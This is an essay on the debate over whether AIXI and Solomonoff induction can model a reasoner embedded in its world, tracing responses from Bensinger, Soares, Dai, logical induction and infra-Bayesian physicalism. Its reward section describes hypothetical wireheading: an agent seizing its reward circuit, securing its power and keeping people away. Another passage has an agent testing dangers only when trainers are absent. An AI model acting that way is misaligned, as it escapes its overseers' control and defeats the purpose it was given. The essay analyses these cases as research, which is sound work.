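The fullest statement of the objection is by Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI called Xia. It builds on an earlier post of his, and the argument of the two together is roughly this:

1. Solomonoff induction treats the world as a machine that produces experiences for the reasoner, and its hypotheses are programs that print those experiences.
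2. It can therefore consider many causes of its experiences, but it can't consider different ways in which its own computations might be part of the world.
3. Any reasoner that someone builds will be a physical object, which other objects can destroy, damage or improve.
4. To choose well, it has to predict what such events would do to its own thinking.
5. So Solomonoff induction is the wrong ideal for it, even with unlimited computing power.

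Bensinger wanted a reasoner to consider simple physical worlds together with bridge hypotheses about its own place in them. This is the aim of naturalized induction. Others had already made progress on the problem, and he wrote his posts partly to gather the introductory material in one place.

He illustrated the fault with three symptoms. In the first, someone finds enough computing power to build AIXI and rewards it for scientific discoveries. It does so well that its owners let it design its own experiments. One it chooses is to crush its own head with an anvil. Yudkowsky called this the anvil problem.

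AIXI expects to receive more observations and rewards after the anvil lands, though Bensinger admits that it's hard to say which ones. It might expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If grit on the camera lens has spoiled its view in the past, it might expect to see better without the camera. It might even expect to lift heavier things once its clumsy body is gone. He compares AIXI to people who know that brain damage impairs the mind but believe that destroying the whole brain frees the mind.

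Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't help here because it limits the loss only on data that arrive, and no data arrive after the anvil has landed. If programs agree about everything up to that point but disagree about what follows, no data will ever favor one over another, so the prediction of what follows depends on their starting weights. This doesn't harm a pure predictor, since nobody will score its predictions about the time after its destruction. But an agent that relies on those predictions to decide whether to drop the anvil can be badly misled.

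### Programs that stop

Bensinger argues that including programs that can halt, and treating halting as death, would not help. Suppose a program fits all the data so far and halts when an anvil fills the camera's view. Removing the instruction to halt makes the program shorter, and it still fits the data equally well because the agent's experiences have never ended before. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the shorter program has about a million times more weight, and nothing the agent observes before the anvil lands will change that.

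Adding a special symbol for death fails for the same reason, since a reasoner that has seen only 0s and 1s has little reason to predict a 2. Xia points out that Solomonoff induction would easily predict that 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will fall to 0 and stay there. Bensinger answers that an agent's experiences up to the edge of a cliff don't look like a countdown. He asks readers to imagine burning and cutting themselves in implausible ways while trying to make toast. They might expect more injuries, but they would hardly conclude that another attempt would end the universe.

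This argument's weak point is its assumption that halting always takes extra code. The commenter Cyan had the opposite intuition, that a program would need extra code to apply the same physics to everything but make an exception for one machine, which goes on having experiences after an anvil has flattened it. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every program in the mixture already has to treat that machine as special, because the program has to get the agent's observations from it.

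Neither intuition settles the question, because the answer depends on how the shortest program finds the agent's observations in the world it simulates, and nobody knows that. Suppose the program reads them from a chip behind the camera. After the anvil crushes the chip, the program might print whatever now lies in that place, or it might search for the chip forever and print nothing more. Cole Wyeth, who has discussed the problem with Hutter, noted that the standard version of AIXI already considers histories that end, because some programs run forever without printing anything further. He saw no reason why such a history couldn't sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis.

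Even an agent that believed it could die might not avoid death. A program that stops printing contributes nothing to the sum in AIXI's formula, so AIXI values that future at zero. Zero is the worst possible value if rewards range from 0 to 1, but the best if they range from −1 to 0. In the second case, an agent that expected the anvil to end its experiences would have a good reason to drop it on itself.

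### Whether AIXI could learn to avoid death

Bensinger asked three AIXI specialists to comment and published their replies anonymously. One saw no real distinction between receiving no more observations and receiving the same observation forever, such as "black" or "nothing", along with the worst possible reward. AIXI considers every computable future, including that one. The specialist wrote that AIXI may not know an anvil is dangerous before it drops one, but that the same is true of any learner, including a human.

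Another critic, V_V, made much the same point more generally, arguing that learning by trial and error is dangerous wherever a single mistake can be final, whether or not the learner has a model of itself. Cyan added that small children would soon maim or kill themselves this way if their parents didn't watch them. Bensinger agreed about the children, but said the important question was whether AIXI, like a child, would start with no idea of death and eventually form one. If it does, he wrote, then his own criticism is "very wrong".

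That concession makes the dispute partly about what AIXI can learn. Xia proposes training it with small punishments that increase as it gets closer to an anvil or a cliff. Bensinger objects that this would teach AIXI to predict the trainers, since they are the source of the punishments. It would notice that their hands move towards a button just before each punishment, and suspect that the cliff is harmless when no hands are near the button. The first time it was alone, it could test this by walking towards the edge, and would find that nothing bad happened. The trainers also could not warn it about dangers they had not foreseen.

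itaibn0 suggested a better way to learn. Suppose AIXI runs on several machines in different places, which share all their data. When something destroys one of them, AIXI can no longer see or do anything in that place. If it has ten machines and has lost three, it can learn the general rule that destroying a machine ends its contact with that place. The rule also covers the tenth machine, and a program that made an exception for it would need extra code. In this case, the preference for short programs favours the right answer.

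One reader asked why AIXI would care about losing its machines, since it would see them only as strange buildings that happen to be useful. itaibn0 replied that even a reasoner that fully understood its situation would have no reason to care if the loss didn't make its goals harder to achieve. This is a good reply, though itaibn0 deliberately left out harder cases, such as cutting the cables between the machines, where it becomes unclear which part is the agent.

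Watching other agents is less reliable. In another reader's version, several AIXItls share a room and can read each other's data. After an anvil crushes one of them, the rest receive only garbage from it and might conclude that they should stay away from anvils too. Someone objected that each survivor's own data would continue as before, so it would have seen only one more event in the outside world. Bensinger thinks people have an advantage here because they regard themselves as one mind among many, so when they see others die, they can draw conclusions about a group that includes them.

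According to Wyeth, Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. A robot that writes on paper can see its own hand and what it has written, so AIXI would build up a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. This seems plausible, provided the robot gets enough safe experience before it meets anything fatal. It supports the view that AIXI could learn to protect its body, but Bensinger was worried about the part that AIXI might not model.

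### Faults that come from the reward

The second symptom, which Bensinger calls preference solipsism, is that AIXI values only its inputs. As AIXItl learned about its own hardware, it would find a circuit that registers its rewards. If it tested the difference, it would find that the circuit's state predicted its rewards better than anything further away did, including the people who were supposed to give them. It could then take control of the circuit and give itself the maximum reward forever. This would not be a mistake by its own standards, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted it to do something useful.

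Dai recalled making this argument to Hutter in 2002 and getting no reply. Hutter later wrote that AIXI would probably resist tampering with its reward, because tampering was unlikely to help it survive in the long run, just as most people avoid hard drugs. His reasoning holds only if tampering shortens the agent's future, which it would not do if the agent could first secure its power supply and keep people away from the circuit.

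Most of this has little to do with how AIXI predicts. In 2011 Ring and Orseau considered four agents based on AIXI, each with access to an imaginary "delusion box" that would let it write its own inputs. One sought rewards, one tried to reach goals, one tried to predict correctly and one sought knowledge. They argued that all except the knowledge-seeker would use the box constantly. The four are variations of a single agent, so this difference must come from what they are trying to achieve. Bensinger acknowledged that some agents that seize their rewards aren't Cartesian, and that some Cartesian agents don't seize them.

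The specialist who had discussed death was fairly relaxed about controlling AIXI, and suggested that people could teach it as adults teach children, by punishing it whenever it began to explore anything dangerous. Because AIXI explores only as much as it calculates to be worthwhile, this might even be easier than raising a teenager, though keeping control over long periods could be very hard. The specialist also thought a more pessimistic version might be very easy to control and still very capable.

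The commenter jimrandomh thought that an agent whose goals concern only a sensory channel had already lost, but saw no reason to build a Solomonoff-style agent that way.

 

One suggestion was that if an agent's goals were about its model of the world instead of its perceptions, it could find itself in that model, and the problem of self-knowledge would disappear. Other readers replied that they couldn't see how to write such a program, since an agent has only its perceptions to work from. Mennen had already described a version of AIXI with preferences about the environment. Bensinger expected it to make the reward problem easier to handle, but still considered it Cartesian because it is built on Solomonoff induction. The formula still assumes that the agent will always choose its own actions, whatever its goals are.

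### Changes to the chip

That assumption causes the third symptom, which is that AIXI doesn't see that changing its hardware would change its thinking. It might learn everything about the computer attached to its camera but not treat that computer as itself, so it would have no reason to protect or improve the computer's ability to reason. Soares gave the example of a cosmic ray that alters the memory of a machine running AIXItl. The agent might notice that the memory's contents match its own calculations, but it would not pay a penny to protect them, because its formula assumes that it will still be AIXItl afterwards.

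The specialist replied that AIXI can represent such changes as facts about its environment. Suppose that after cycle 718, something alters the chip so that choosing action 1 has the effect of action 2. This is another computable environment. AIXI will believe that it chose action 1, see the wrong arm move, and learn to allow for the change. It can do the same for any change that alters its actions or observations in a computable way. A chip that can run AIXI needs no improvement, and AIXI can still learn to upgrade the rest of the robot.

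This answers the claim that AIXI can't represent damage at all, but it is less convincing about damage to the reasoning itself. In the button example, the mixture includes programs that replace the robot's later actions with random ones. But if describing that change takes 20 extra bits, those programs start with about a millionth of the weight of programs in which the robot's actions keep their effect. Unless the robot has seen similar damage before, it will press the button. The specialist's AIXI learns from seeing the wrong arm move, but a robot with a ruined chip no longer has an AIXI to do the learning. Other defenders had suggested that AIXI could think of its altered self as a successor that takes over its body. Mennen replied that such hypotheses would help only if they dominated AIXI's predictions before the first alteration.

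Cyan had long argued that Solomonoff induction could learn all the relevant facts, but found a limit to what it could learn when trying to describe the process in detail. A program could simulate the robot's surroundings so faithfully that the simulation includes the robot and its chip. The program would start from the voltage on the robot's output wire and compute what the robot will sense next. It would never have to follow the signal through the chip to the next output, because AIXI's formula supplies that output. Cyan then conceded the point to Soares, though a later comment about the exact definition of AIXI reopened some of the doubt.

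### Soares's two games

Soares argued in 2014 that AIXItl would fail even in some situations where it had no need to become more intelligent. He designed a five-step game for Botworld, a simulated grid in which the robots' programs are part of the world. One robot, Rob, has cargo worth $1, and another, Omega, has cargo worth $100. Omega will drop its cargo on the third step, but only if Rob has committed to dropping its own.

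Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it checks Rob's first eight memory registers, which must clearly show that Rob will drop its cargo on the next step and do nothing else. A small program written for the purpose can arrange the registers, make the trade and carry the $100 home. AIXItl controls only its output register and can't rewrite the others, so it never gets the $100, however long it trains.

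Readers objected that the fault lay in the wiring. itaibn0 compared the setup to a robot whose body can't move properly, which would defeat any program, and added that people can't rewrite their own brains at will either. Another reader proposed letting AIXItl output a new program for the robot, which would run for a while before a backup restored AIXItl. Soares had anticipated something like this, and wrote that if AIXItl can overwrite its own code, the theorems about it may no longer apply after the first step, since nobody can be sure that the new program will even have a model of its environment. He thought it might be possible to train such an agent to win, but didn't know how.

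The objection about wiring is largely right. AIXItl would lose this game even if it understood the situation perfectly, so the game doesn't reveal a false belief. It does show that AIXItl doesn't beat every other agent with the same limits when the agent's own code can affect the result.

His second game is closer to real life because Omega measures heat instead of inspecting code. Rob can cooperate or exploit, but finding out how to exploit takes a long calculation. If both robots cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits a cooperative Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets nothing. If Omega defects, both get 1. Omega can detect the heat from a long calculation, and it defects whenever Rob warms up. Rob should therefore skip the calculation and cooperate, for a payoff of 2. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs in every cycle and can't stop, so it warms up and gets 1.

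One reader suggested that Rob could run hot all the time and cooperate anyway. Omega could then infer nothing about Rob's plans from the heat, and might learn to ignore it. Soares agreed that this could work against some opponents, but not against one that has firmly committed to punishing any agent that heats up. The heat is a side effect of thinking, and AIXI's formula leaves out such side effects. In the formula, only the chosen action affects the environment, so the calculation that leads to it uses no resources and has no effects of its own.

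### Whether updateless decision theory removes the problem

Dai thought Bensinger was putting a lot of effort into a problem that might already have a solution. Dai had proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent considers what each output would lead to in each possible universe, and picks the output with the best results.

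He argued that mathematical facts have physical consequences. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, so no physical computer that searches for such numbers will ever find any. A decision procedure's output is also a mathematical fact, and it has consequences wherever a physical system carries out that procedure. An agent that can reason about such facts in general shouldn't need special bridge hypotheses about itself.

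This handles the game against a copy. Both players carry out the same function, so its output settles both moves, and the agent compares both players getting 2 with both getting 1. A reader explained how the theory would also handle the anvil. The agent would look through its models of the world for everything that depends on its output and find that dropping the anvil leaves much less of the world under its influence. Unless it had very strange preferences, it would choose something else. The agent also has no reward channel to seize, because its preferences are about the world.

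Yudkowsky agreed that the theory might answer one part of the problem, but wouldn't call it a full solution. It doesn't specify how much weight each possible universe should have, or how to recognise which processes inside a universe are equivalent to the agent. It also doesn't explain how an agent can reason about a world much larger than itself without simulating every atom, or how the agent should modify its own parts.

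Dai accepted that the weighting of universes was still an open problem. He hoped that several other open problems would turn out to be cases of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Any general AI would have to deal with that anyway. Yudkowsky found this hope slightly suspicious and compared it to expecting the one correct prior to emerge from a good general theory of probability.

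Yudkowsky and Dai also disagreed about whether the theory had removed the Cartesian boundary. The version Yudkowsky wrote as an equation chooses the best rule for turning sensory inputs into actions, which assumes that the agent already knows what counts as an input. Dai saw no difficulty, because a simple device could digitize whatever the sensors detect and pass it on. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if someone added a new sensor. He wanted an AI that could treat any event in its memory as an observation and learn from it, and he didn't think his equation suited that aim well.

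Dai's approach does better than AIXI on the examples that began the dispute, because it allows an agent's choice to be an event in the world. But it requires the agent to reason about mathematical facts it can't yet prove, and in 2014 nobody had satisfactorily explained how to do that. Bensinger replied that combining two problems is progress only if the combined problem is easier to solve or teaches people something about the original one.

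## What MIRI researchers tried in its place

MIRI's researchers went on to work on both problems. In 2016 they produced a mathematical theory of reasoning about what follows from what one already knows. Their work on learning about a world that contains the learner mostly produced clearer questions. They stopped treating Solomonoff induction as a foundation to build on. Instead, they used it as an example of what a good answer looks like and treated its assumptions as a list of things they didn't yet understand.

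### Bridge hypotheses

*Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020) collects Bensinger's posts on the problem of that name. In one post, he imagines a robot called Cai that lives in a world of coloured tiles, is itself made of tiles, and wants as many grey tiles as possible. Its only sensor is on its left side and its motor is on its right.

The physics of Cai's world describes how tiles change, but not what Cai experiences. To use what it sees as evidence, Cai also needs a bridge hypothesis, for instance that its experiences of colour depend on the middle tile of its left side. Cai can then work out that damage to this tile would leave it acting on bad information and lead to fewer grey tiles, so it has a reason to protect the tile even if its programmers never mentioned the danger. It can also consider that an anvil might end its experiences. Solomonoff induction, by contrast, has a single,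 fixed bridge hypothesis.

Treating thoughts and things as the same kind of thing would cause the opposite problem. Bensinger's example is TALE-SPIN, a 1976 story-writing program. In one of its stories, Henry Ant falls into a river. The program handled falling as if a character called gravity had carried Henry there, which put gravity in the river too. Gravity couldn't swim and had no friends to rescue it, so it drowned.

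One reader doubted that a reasoner needs bridge hypotheses, because people also start out feeling that mind and body are separate, then learn from experience that drugs and injuries affect thinking. This shows that a learner can correct a wrong starting picture. But people can evidently represent the correct picture once the evidence arrives, and Bensinger's complaint was that Solomonoff induction can't. His proposal also had a large gap, since nobody had worked out which bridge hypotheses to allow or how much weight to give each one.

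### The missing scoring rule

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, tried to state exactly what problem a replacement would have to solve. He first showed that Solomonoff induction answers a precise question. Suppose an environment is any program M that prints bits. A forecaster A predicts each bit, and its score on M is its total log loss with the sign reversed. Its overall score is

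score(A) = Σ 2^(−length(M)) × (score of A on M), summed over all programs M.

Solomonoff induction is the ideal solution to the problem of getting the highest score. A small case shows why. Suppose there are only two environments, a 2-bit program that prints 1s and a 3-bit program that prints 0s, with weights of 1/4 and 1/8. A forecaster who gives the first bit a probability p of being a 1 scores

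(1/4) log₂ p + (1/8) log₂ (1 − p).

A probability of 50 per cent scores −0.375, and 90 per cent scores −0.453. The best choice is 2/3, which scores −0.344. Solomonoff induction predicts the same probability, because the program for 1s has 2/3 of the total weight.

Soares wanted a similar score for a reasoner inside its environment, and found at least three open questions:

1. Which environments should count? Most programs don't contain the reasoner, so it would be strange to test it on them. But nobody had defined what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The set also has to include the real world, whose physics may still surprise us.
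2. What counts as success? A reasoner inside the world can build better sensors, or make its surroundings easier to predict. A robot that covered its own camera could predict a black picture perfectly.
3. How much weight should each environment get? Counting bits works for programs that print sequences, but it's unclear how to measure the simplicity of a possible reality.

Limiting Solomonoff induction to a practical amount of computation doesn't solve any of these problems. Like AIXItl, a reasoner with a limit on running time can't consider programs as slow as itself. Any program that simulates a world containing the reasoner must be at least that slow, so the reasoner assigns zero probability to its own existence.

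Goals about the world raise a further problem. Soares imagines judging an agent by how much diamond it creates, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Scoring the agent requires finding the atoms inside whatever program represents the world. If the program simulates quantum fields, atoms correspond only roughly to patterns in it. A critic in the dispute about many worlds could raise the difficulty of reading a world out of a program as an objection, but anyone who wants to build an agent that makes diamonds has to solve it.

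Soares showed how much Solomonoff had settled by putting the forecaster outside the world it predicts. He also showed what a replacement would have to specify before anyone could prove a theorem about it, though he didn't claim to have answers.

### Uncertainty about what follows

A reasoner smaller than its world can't calculate everything that its theories imply. Suppose someone knows that a computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. The calculation has no random or hidden inputs, so the person could work out the answer by thinking for long enough. Until then, their uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty.

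Ordinary probability theory does not allow for it. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then arithmetic implies that it is a 7, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

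*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains what goes wrong when an agent gives mathematical statements starting probabilities and applies Bayes' rule as proofs come in. It follows from Gödel's work that no computable set of probabilities can agree with everything a reasonably rich mathematical theory implies. A computable prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and the probabilities can keep swinging forever.

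Something similar can happen to someone who tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time or 60 per cent. When there have been 20 more heads than tails, the odds are about 3,300 to 1 in favour of 60 per cent, and when there have been 20 more tails than heads, they are about 3,300 to 1 in favour of 40 per cent. Both situations will keep recurring if the tosses go on long enough, so this person will keep becoming almost certain of one false hypothesis and then the other.

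### Logical induction

Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, and his colleagues replaced Bayes' rule with a market. It works as follows:

1. A slow process proves theorems. By day n, for example, it might have listed everything that can be proved in n characters or fewer.
2. Each mathematical statement has a price between $0 and $1, which stands for the reasoner's probability. A share in the statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
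3. Traders are computer programs that see the prices each day and decide what to buy and sell. The time they take on day n may grow only as fast as some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.
4. Each day one values a trader's holdings in every way that the theorems proved so far leave open. A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed loss but can rise without limit.
5. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits its prices.

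Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the proof arrives on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has at most $4.50 at risk before then. Once the proof arrives, every share is certain to be worth $1. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead, and its profit keeps growing, so a reasoner with these prices is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If someone then proves that at least one of the statements is true, the twenty shares are together worth at least $10, even if nobody ever learns which one is true. The criterion therefore penalizes prices that are inconsistent with each other, as well as prices that turn out wrong.

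It isn't obvious that prices like this exist, because they depend on what the traders do and the traders react to the prices. For example, the statement "This statement's price is below 50 cents" is true when its price is below 50 cents, so buyers profit, and false otherwise, so sellers profit. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would want to trade at every price. The rules therefore require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, so a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones does nothing at some price in between. Each day, the algorithm combines more of the traders into one big trader and looks for prices that this combined trader can't exploit.

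One of the theorems shows that a logical inductor can learn to assign high probability to statements before they are proved. For example, a program might always print 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a particular input n proves it for that input, but the running time grows enormously with n. The statement "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down even when it would take centuries to check.

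Suppose the price of the nth statement on day n fell below 90 cents infinitely many times. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the program to finish, collect at least 10 cents of profit, and repeat. It would never risk more than a dollar, and its profits would grow without limit. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so the price can fall below 90 cents only finitely many times. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below a dollar. From some day onwards, the reasoner is nearly certain of each new statement by day n, however long the proof takes. If the digits of pi are hard to predict, it also learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a distant digit is a 7.

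### What it repairs and what it leaves

Logical induction removes the assumption that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs at once, and the algorithm is computable. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor does better than the universal prior in the limit. This is consistent with the proof that no computable predictor can match Solomonoff induction, because the result concerns the prices that the market settles on after unlimited time. No program can calculate those prices, although the prices on a given day are computable. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, accordingly promise universal induction from experience "given enough time to think".

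That qualification is serious because Solomonoff induction's guarantee limits its total extra loss, whereas a logical inductor's theorems mostly guarantee that mistakes will stop eventually, with no useful limit on when. Its inventors note that it wastes computing power and has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about. They describe the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

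It also does little to solve Cai's problem. A logical inductor can form accurate beliefs about its own prices without running into paradoxes, which Solomonoff induction can't do. But those prices are mathematical facts about a computation. To avoid the anvil, a robot needs to connect that computation to a particular chip, and the theory gives no method for doing that.

### AIXI as a foil

By 2018, replacing Solomonoff induction had become one of a larger group of problems. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists naturalized induction alongside logical uncertainty, models that describe the world at several levels of detail, and what happens to an agent's goals when its picture of the world changes. In November of that year, MIRI renamed this group of problems from "naturalized world-models" to "embedded world-models".

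The new name came from *Embedded Agency*, a survey that Demski and Garrabrant first published as a series of illustrated posts. It compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is an embedded agent, meaning she is smaller than her environment, is made of the same stuff, and can be changed by it.

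AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant call it "a bit of a foil" but also an inspiration, because they want to understand Emmy as well as AIXI lets them understand Alexei. They object that AIXI gets its results by being much bigger than the world it has to learn about, which Emmy can't be. They don't object that nobody can run AIXI. They compare themselves to a theorist who studies an abstract model to understand a phenomenon, and who is unmoved when a programmer complains that the model is too slow.

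Even making a choice becomes puzzling for Emmy. Suppose she can take a $5 or a $10 note and cares only about money. AIXI would run its models with each action and compare the results. But Emmy's choice is a fact about her world. If she can work out that she will take one note, the probability that she takes the other is zero, and calculating what she would get by taking it means dividing zero by zero.

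An agent that relies on proofs can even choose the smaller note. Suppose it takes the $5 if it can prove the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing," and otherwise takes the $10. If it found a proof, it would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of the statement would be true. The second half would also be true, because logicians count an "if" sentence as true whenever its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. According to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, anyone who can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

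This illustrates what AIXI leaves out better than the anvil does, because it doesn't depend on guesses about which program is shortest. The survey is less helpful about solutions. It expresses doubt that bridge hypotheses are the right approach, remarking that this is certainly not how one imagines babies learning.

### Deconfusion

Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, explained why MIRI valued this sort of work even without solutions. He called the aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, at ten he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. By 20 he no longer had this problem, because mathematicians such as Georg Cantor had worked out clearer concepts that he could learn. The best mathematicians of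 1700 lived before that work and had been just as confused, although he was no better at mathematics than they were.

On this view, a theory of embedded agency should help engineers see the problem of building a safe AI clearly, but they shouldn't expect it to tell them how to build one. Soares described logical induction as a clue, though not a full answer, to why people use words like "probably" in mathematics. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, wrote that without the idea of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

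It is hard to know when this has worked, since people can feel less confused and still be wrong. Cantor's ideas spread because other mathematicians could check and use them. Logical induction also passes that test as mathematics. It is much harder to check whether it makes anyone better at building safe AI, and Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would consider its research only of academic interest. The same update announced new research that involved writing software, most of which MIRI planned to keep private, so outsiders could judge even less of MIRI's work.

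### Updating without certain observations

Demski's August 2020 essay *Radical Probabilism* questioned another assumption of Solomonoff induction, that every observation is a bit the reasoner knows for certain. Demski drew on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who thought that real observations often don't provide such certainty. The essay links back to *Embedded World-Models*, one part of the survey.

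Suppose someone glimpses a piece of cloth by candlelight, and their probability that it is green rises from 50 to 80 per cent. They haven't learned any statement for certain, so Bayes' rule in its usual form doesn't apply. Jeffrey's rule carries the change through to their other beliefs. If a green cloth has a 60 per cent chance of selling tomorrow and any other colour has a 20 per cent chance, the probability of a sale rises from 40 per cent to

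0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52 per cent.

One can also describe the glimpse as virtual evidence. It moved the odds on green from 1:1 to 4:1, or two bits, even though nobody can write down what the evidence was. Further thought can change beliefs in the same way, just as a logical inductor's prices can change without a new observation. Demski suggested that a teacher could use virtual evidence to give an AI feedback on abstract questions, such as how to think about a problem. Such feedback is awkward to represent in Solomonoff induction.

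Radical probabilism describes a limited reasoner's changes of mind more realistically, but it allows almost any change, so something else has to separate good changes from bad ones. One reader objected that the essay's arguments for convergence and calibration depended either on logical induction or on the agent being able to tell when it was failing, and that an ordinary Bayesian with the same ability might do equally well. The objection seems right that the arguments depend on more than radical probabilism, which only removes a restriction on how beliefs can change. The market in logical induction provides the standard for judging those changes.

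### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, made the most direct attempt at naturalized induction. In late 2021 she and Alexander Appel published a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. In an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she used a towel to illustrate the fault she wanted to correct.

Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that the usual laws of physics hold until all the pixels are black, and that a constant of nature then changes. A physicist would find this absurd because it makes the laws of the universe depend on one camera. But in a theory built around what the camera records, "all pixels black" takes very few bits to describe. If the exception adds only 10 bits, this hypothesis has about a thousandth of the weight of the one in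 which the usual laws continue to hold, and nothing the AI saw before the towel landed counts against it.

The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with worlds too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to be exactly right. Instead of a single probability distribution, the agent uses a set of them and chooses the action that does best in the worst case. Suppose it can predict every second bit of a sequence but knows nothing about the others. It can take either $4 or a bet that pays $10 if the next unknown bit is a 1. A Bayesian who treats the unknown bits as fair coin tosses values the bet at $5 and takes it. If only a third of these bits are 1s, the bet is worth about $3.33 on average. The infra-Bayesian agent takes the $4, because in the worst case the bet pays nothing. For the same reason it would prefer one cent to the bet, so how sensible its choices are depends on the set of possibilities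 it is given.

The "physicalism" part replaces the separate bridge hypothesis. Each hypothesis describes a universe from the outside, without mentioning the agent's camera. The agent knows its own source code and searches that universe for places where the code is running. It expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there. A law of physics that changed with the towel would have to pick out one particular camera in the universe, which takes a long description.

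This answers the complaint that Solomonoff induction leaves out the reasoner. It depends on a definition of when a physical process runs a given program, which was one of the things Soares found missing in 2015. Filan asked about a case where another player has the agent's code and reasons about it without running it. Kosoy saw a connection but doubted its importance, and said she didn't yet have a good solution for games between several such agents.

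A stronger criticism is that these agents' preferences must obey what Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make a universe worse. Such an agent couldn't prefer a universe in which nobody suffers to one that is the same except for an extra mind in agony. Kosoy has acknowledged that the principle is highly counterintuitive for humans. A theory of how to learn about the world probably shouldn't restrict an agent's values that much.

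### Whether they gave up the ideal

MIRI researchers' writing supports both answers. Soares argued that Solomonoff induction works by being larger than its environment, and that such solutions "don't apply when the agent is a subprocess within the environment". Demski and Garrabrant wrote that embedded agents face several problems "different in kind" from the one AIXI solves. In 2014, Bensinger suggested that the field might need an entirely new approach to intelligence.

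Bensinger's collection still describes Solomonoff induction as "currently the leading contender" for a formal account of correct inductive reasoning, and treats studying its limits as an essential step towards stating the new problem. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "a Solomonoff-style approach to the problem of reasoning under logical uncertainty". Soares hoped that a theory of embedded reasoning would produce tools comparable to the universal prior and Kolmogorov complexity.

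MIRI researchers seem to have given up Solomonoff's rule but kept its structure. Solomonoff induction combines a huge collection of simple competing programs, with a proof that none of them can beat the combination by much. Logical induction follows the same pattern with traders in place of programs. The researchers no longer believed that a reasoner gets better simply by coming closer to Solomonoff's rule.

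### What happened to the research team

MIRI (2024) announced in June that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI had turned to persuading governments and the public to shut down development of the most advanced AI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (posting as abramdemski, 2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Demski had then been unemployed for a little over a month and hadn't yet found funding.

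A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) was surprised by the decision. The reader argued that the point of a pause in AI development is to use the extra time, so MIRI should want to support research on the problems it thinks people need to solve. This is a fair challenge, though an organisation that expects disaster soon may reasonably put the pause first.

MIRI kept some of its researchers. A copy of its team page that Longterm Wiki stored in April 2026 lists Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein under "Research", alongside people working on communications and technical governance. Fallenstein started the work that led to MIRI's private research programme of 2018.

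## Whether a universal predictor can model itself

Some of MIRI's researchers, and later Hutter and his colleagues, tried to repair AIXI instead of replacing it. Their work makes the Cartesian complaint precise. AIXI is harder to compute than any world it considers, so a world that contains AIXI is never among its hypotheses. The repairs show that a reasoner can predict itself while keeping most of Solomonoff's rule, at least if it has unlimited computing power. Whether it then makes good decisions depends on its prior and on how it chooses.

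### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

Solomonoff induction is one of its own hypotheses, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out. It averages over all lower semicomputable predictors, which are those whose probabilities a computer can approximate by totals that never fall. The universal prior also has this property, so the mixture includes it.

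The problem arises when an agent has to choose between actions, because AIXI must know which one has the higher expected reward. After a billion steps of approximation, turning left might stand at 0.61 and turning right at 0.60, but a short, slow program could still reverse the order. A program that imitated AIXI inside a simulated world would have to print an action and could not take it back. AIXI's choices are therefore not lower semicomputable. They aren't even limit computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle on the right choice. If AIXI is allowed to fall slightly short of the best choice, such a program does exist, but the choices still lie outside AIXI's set of hypotheses.

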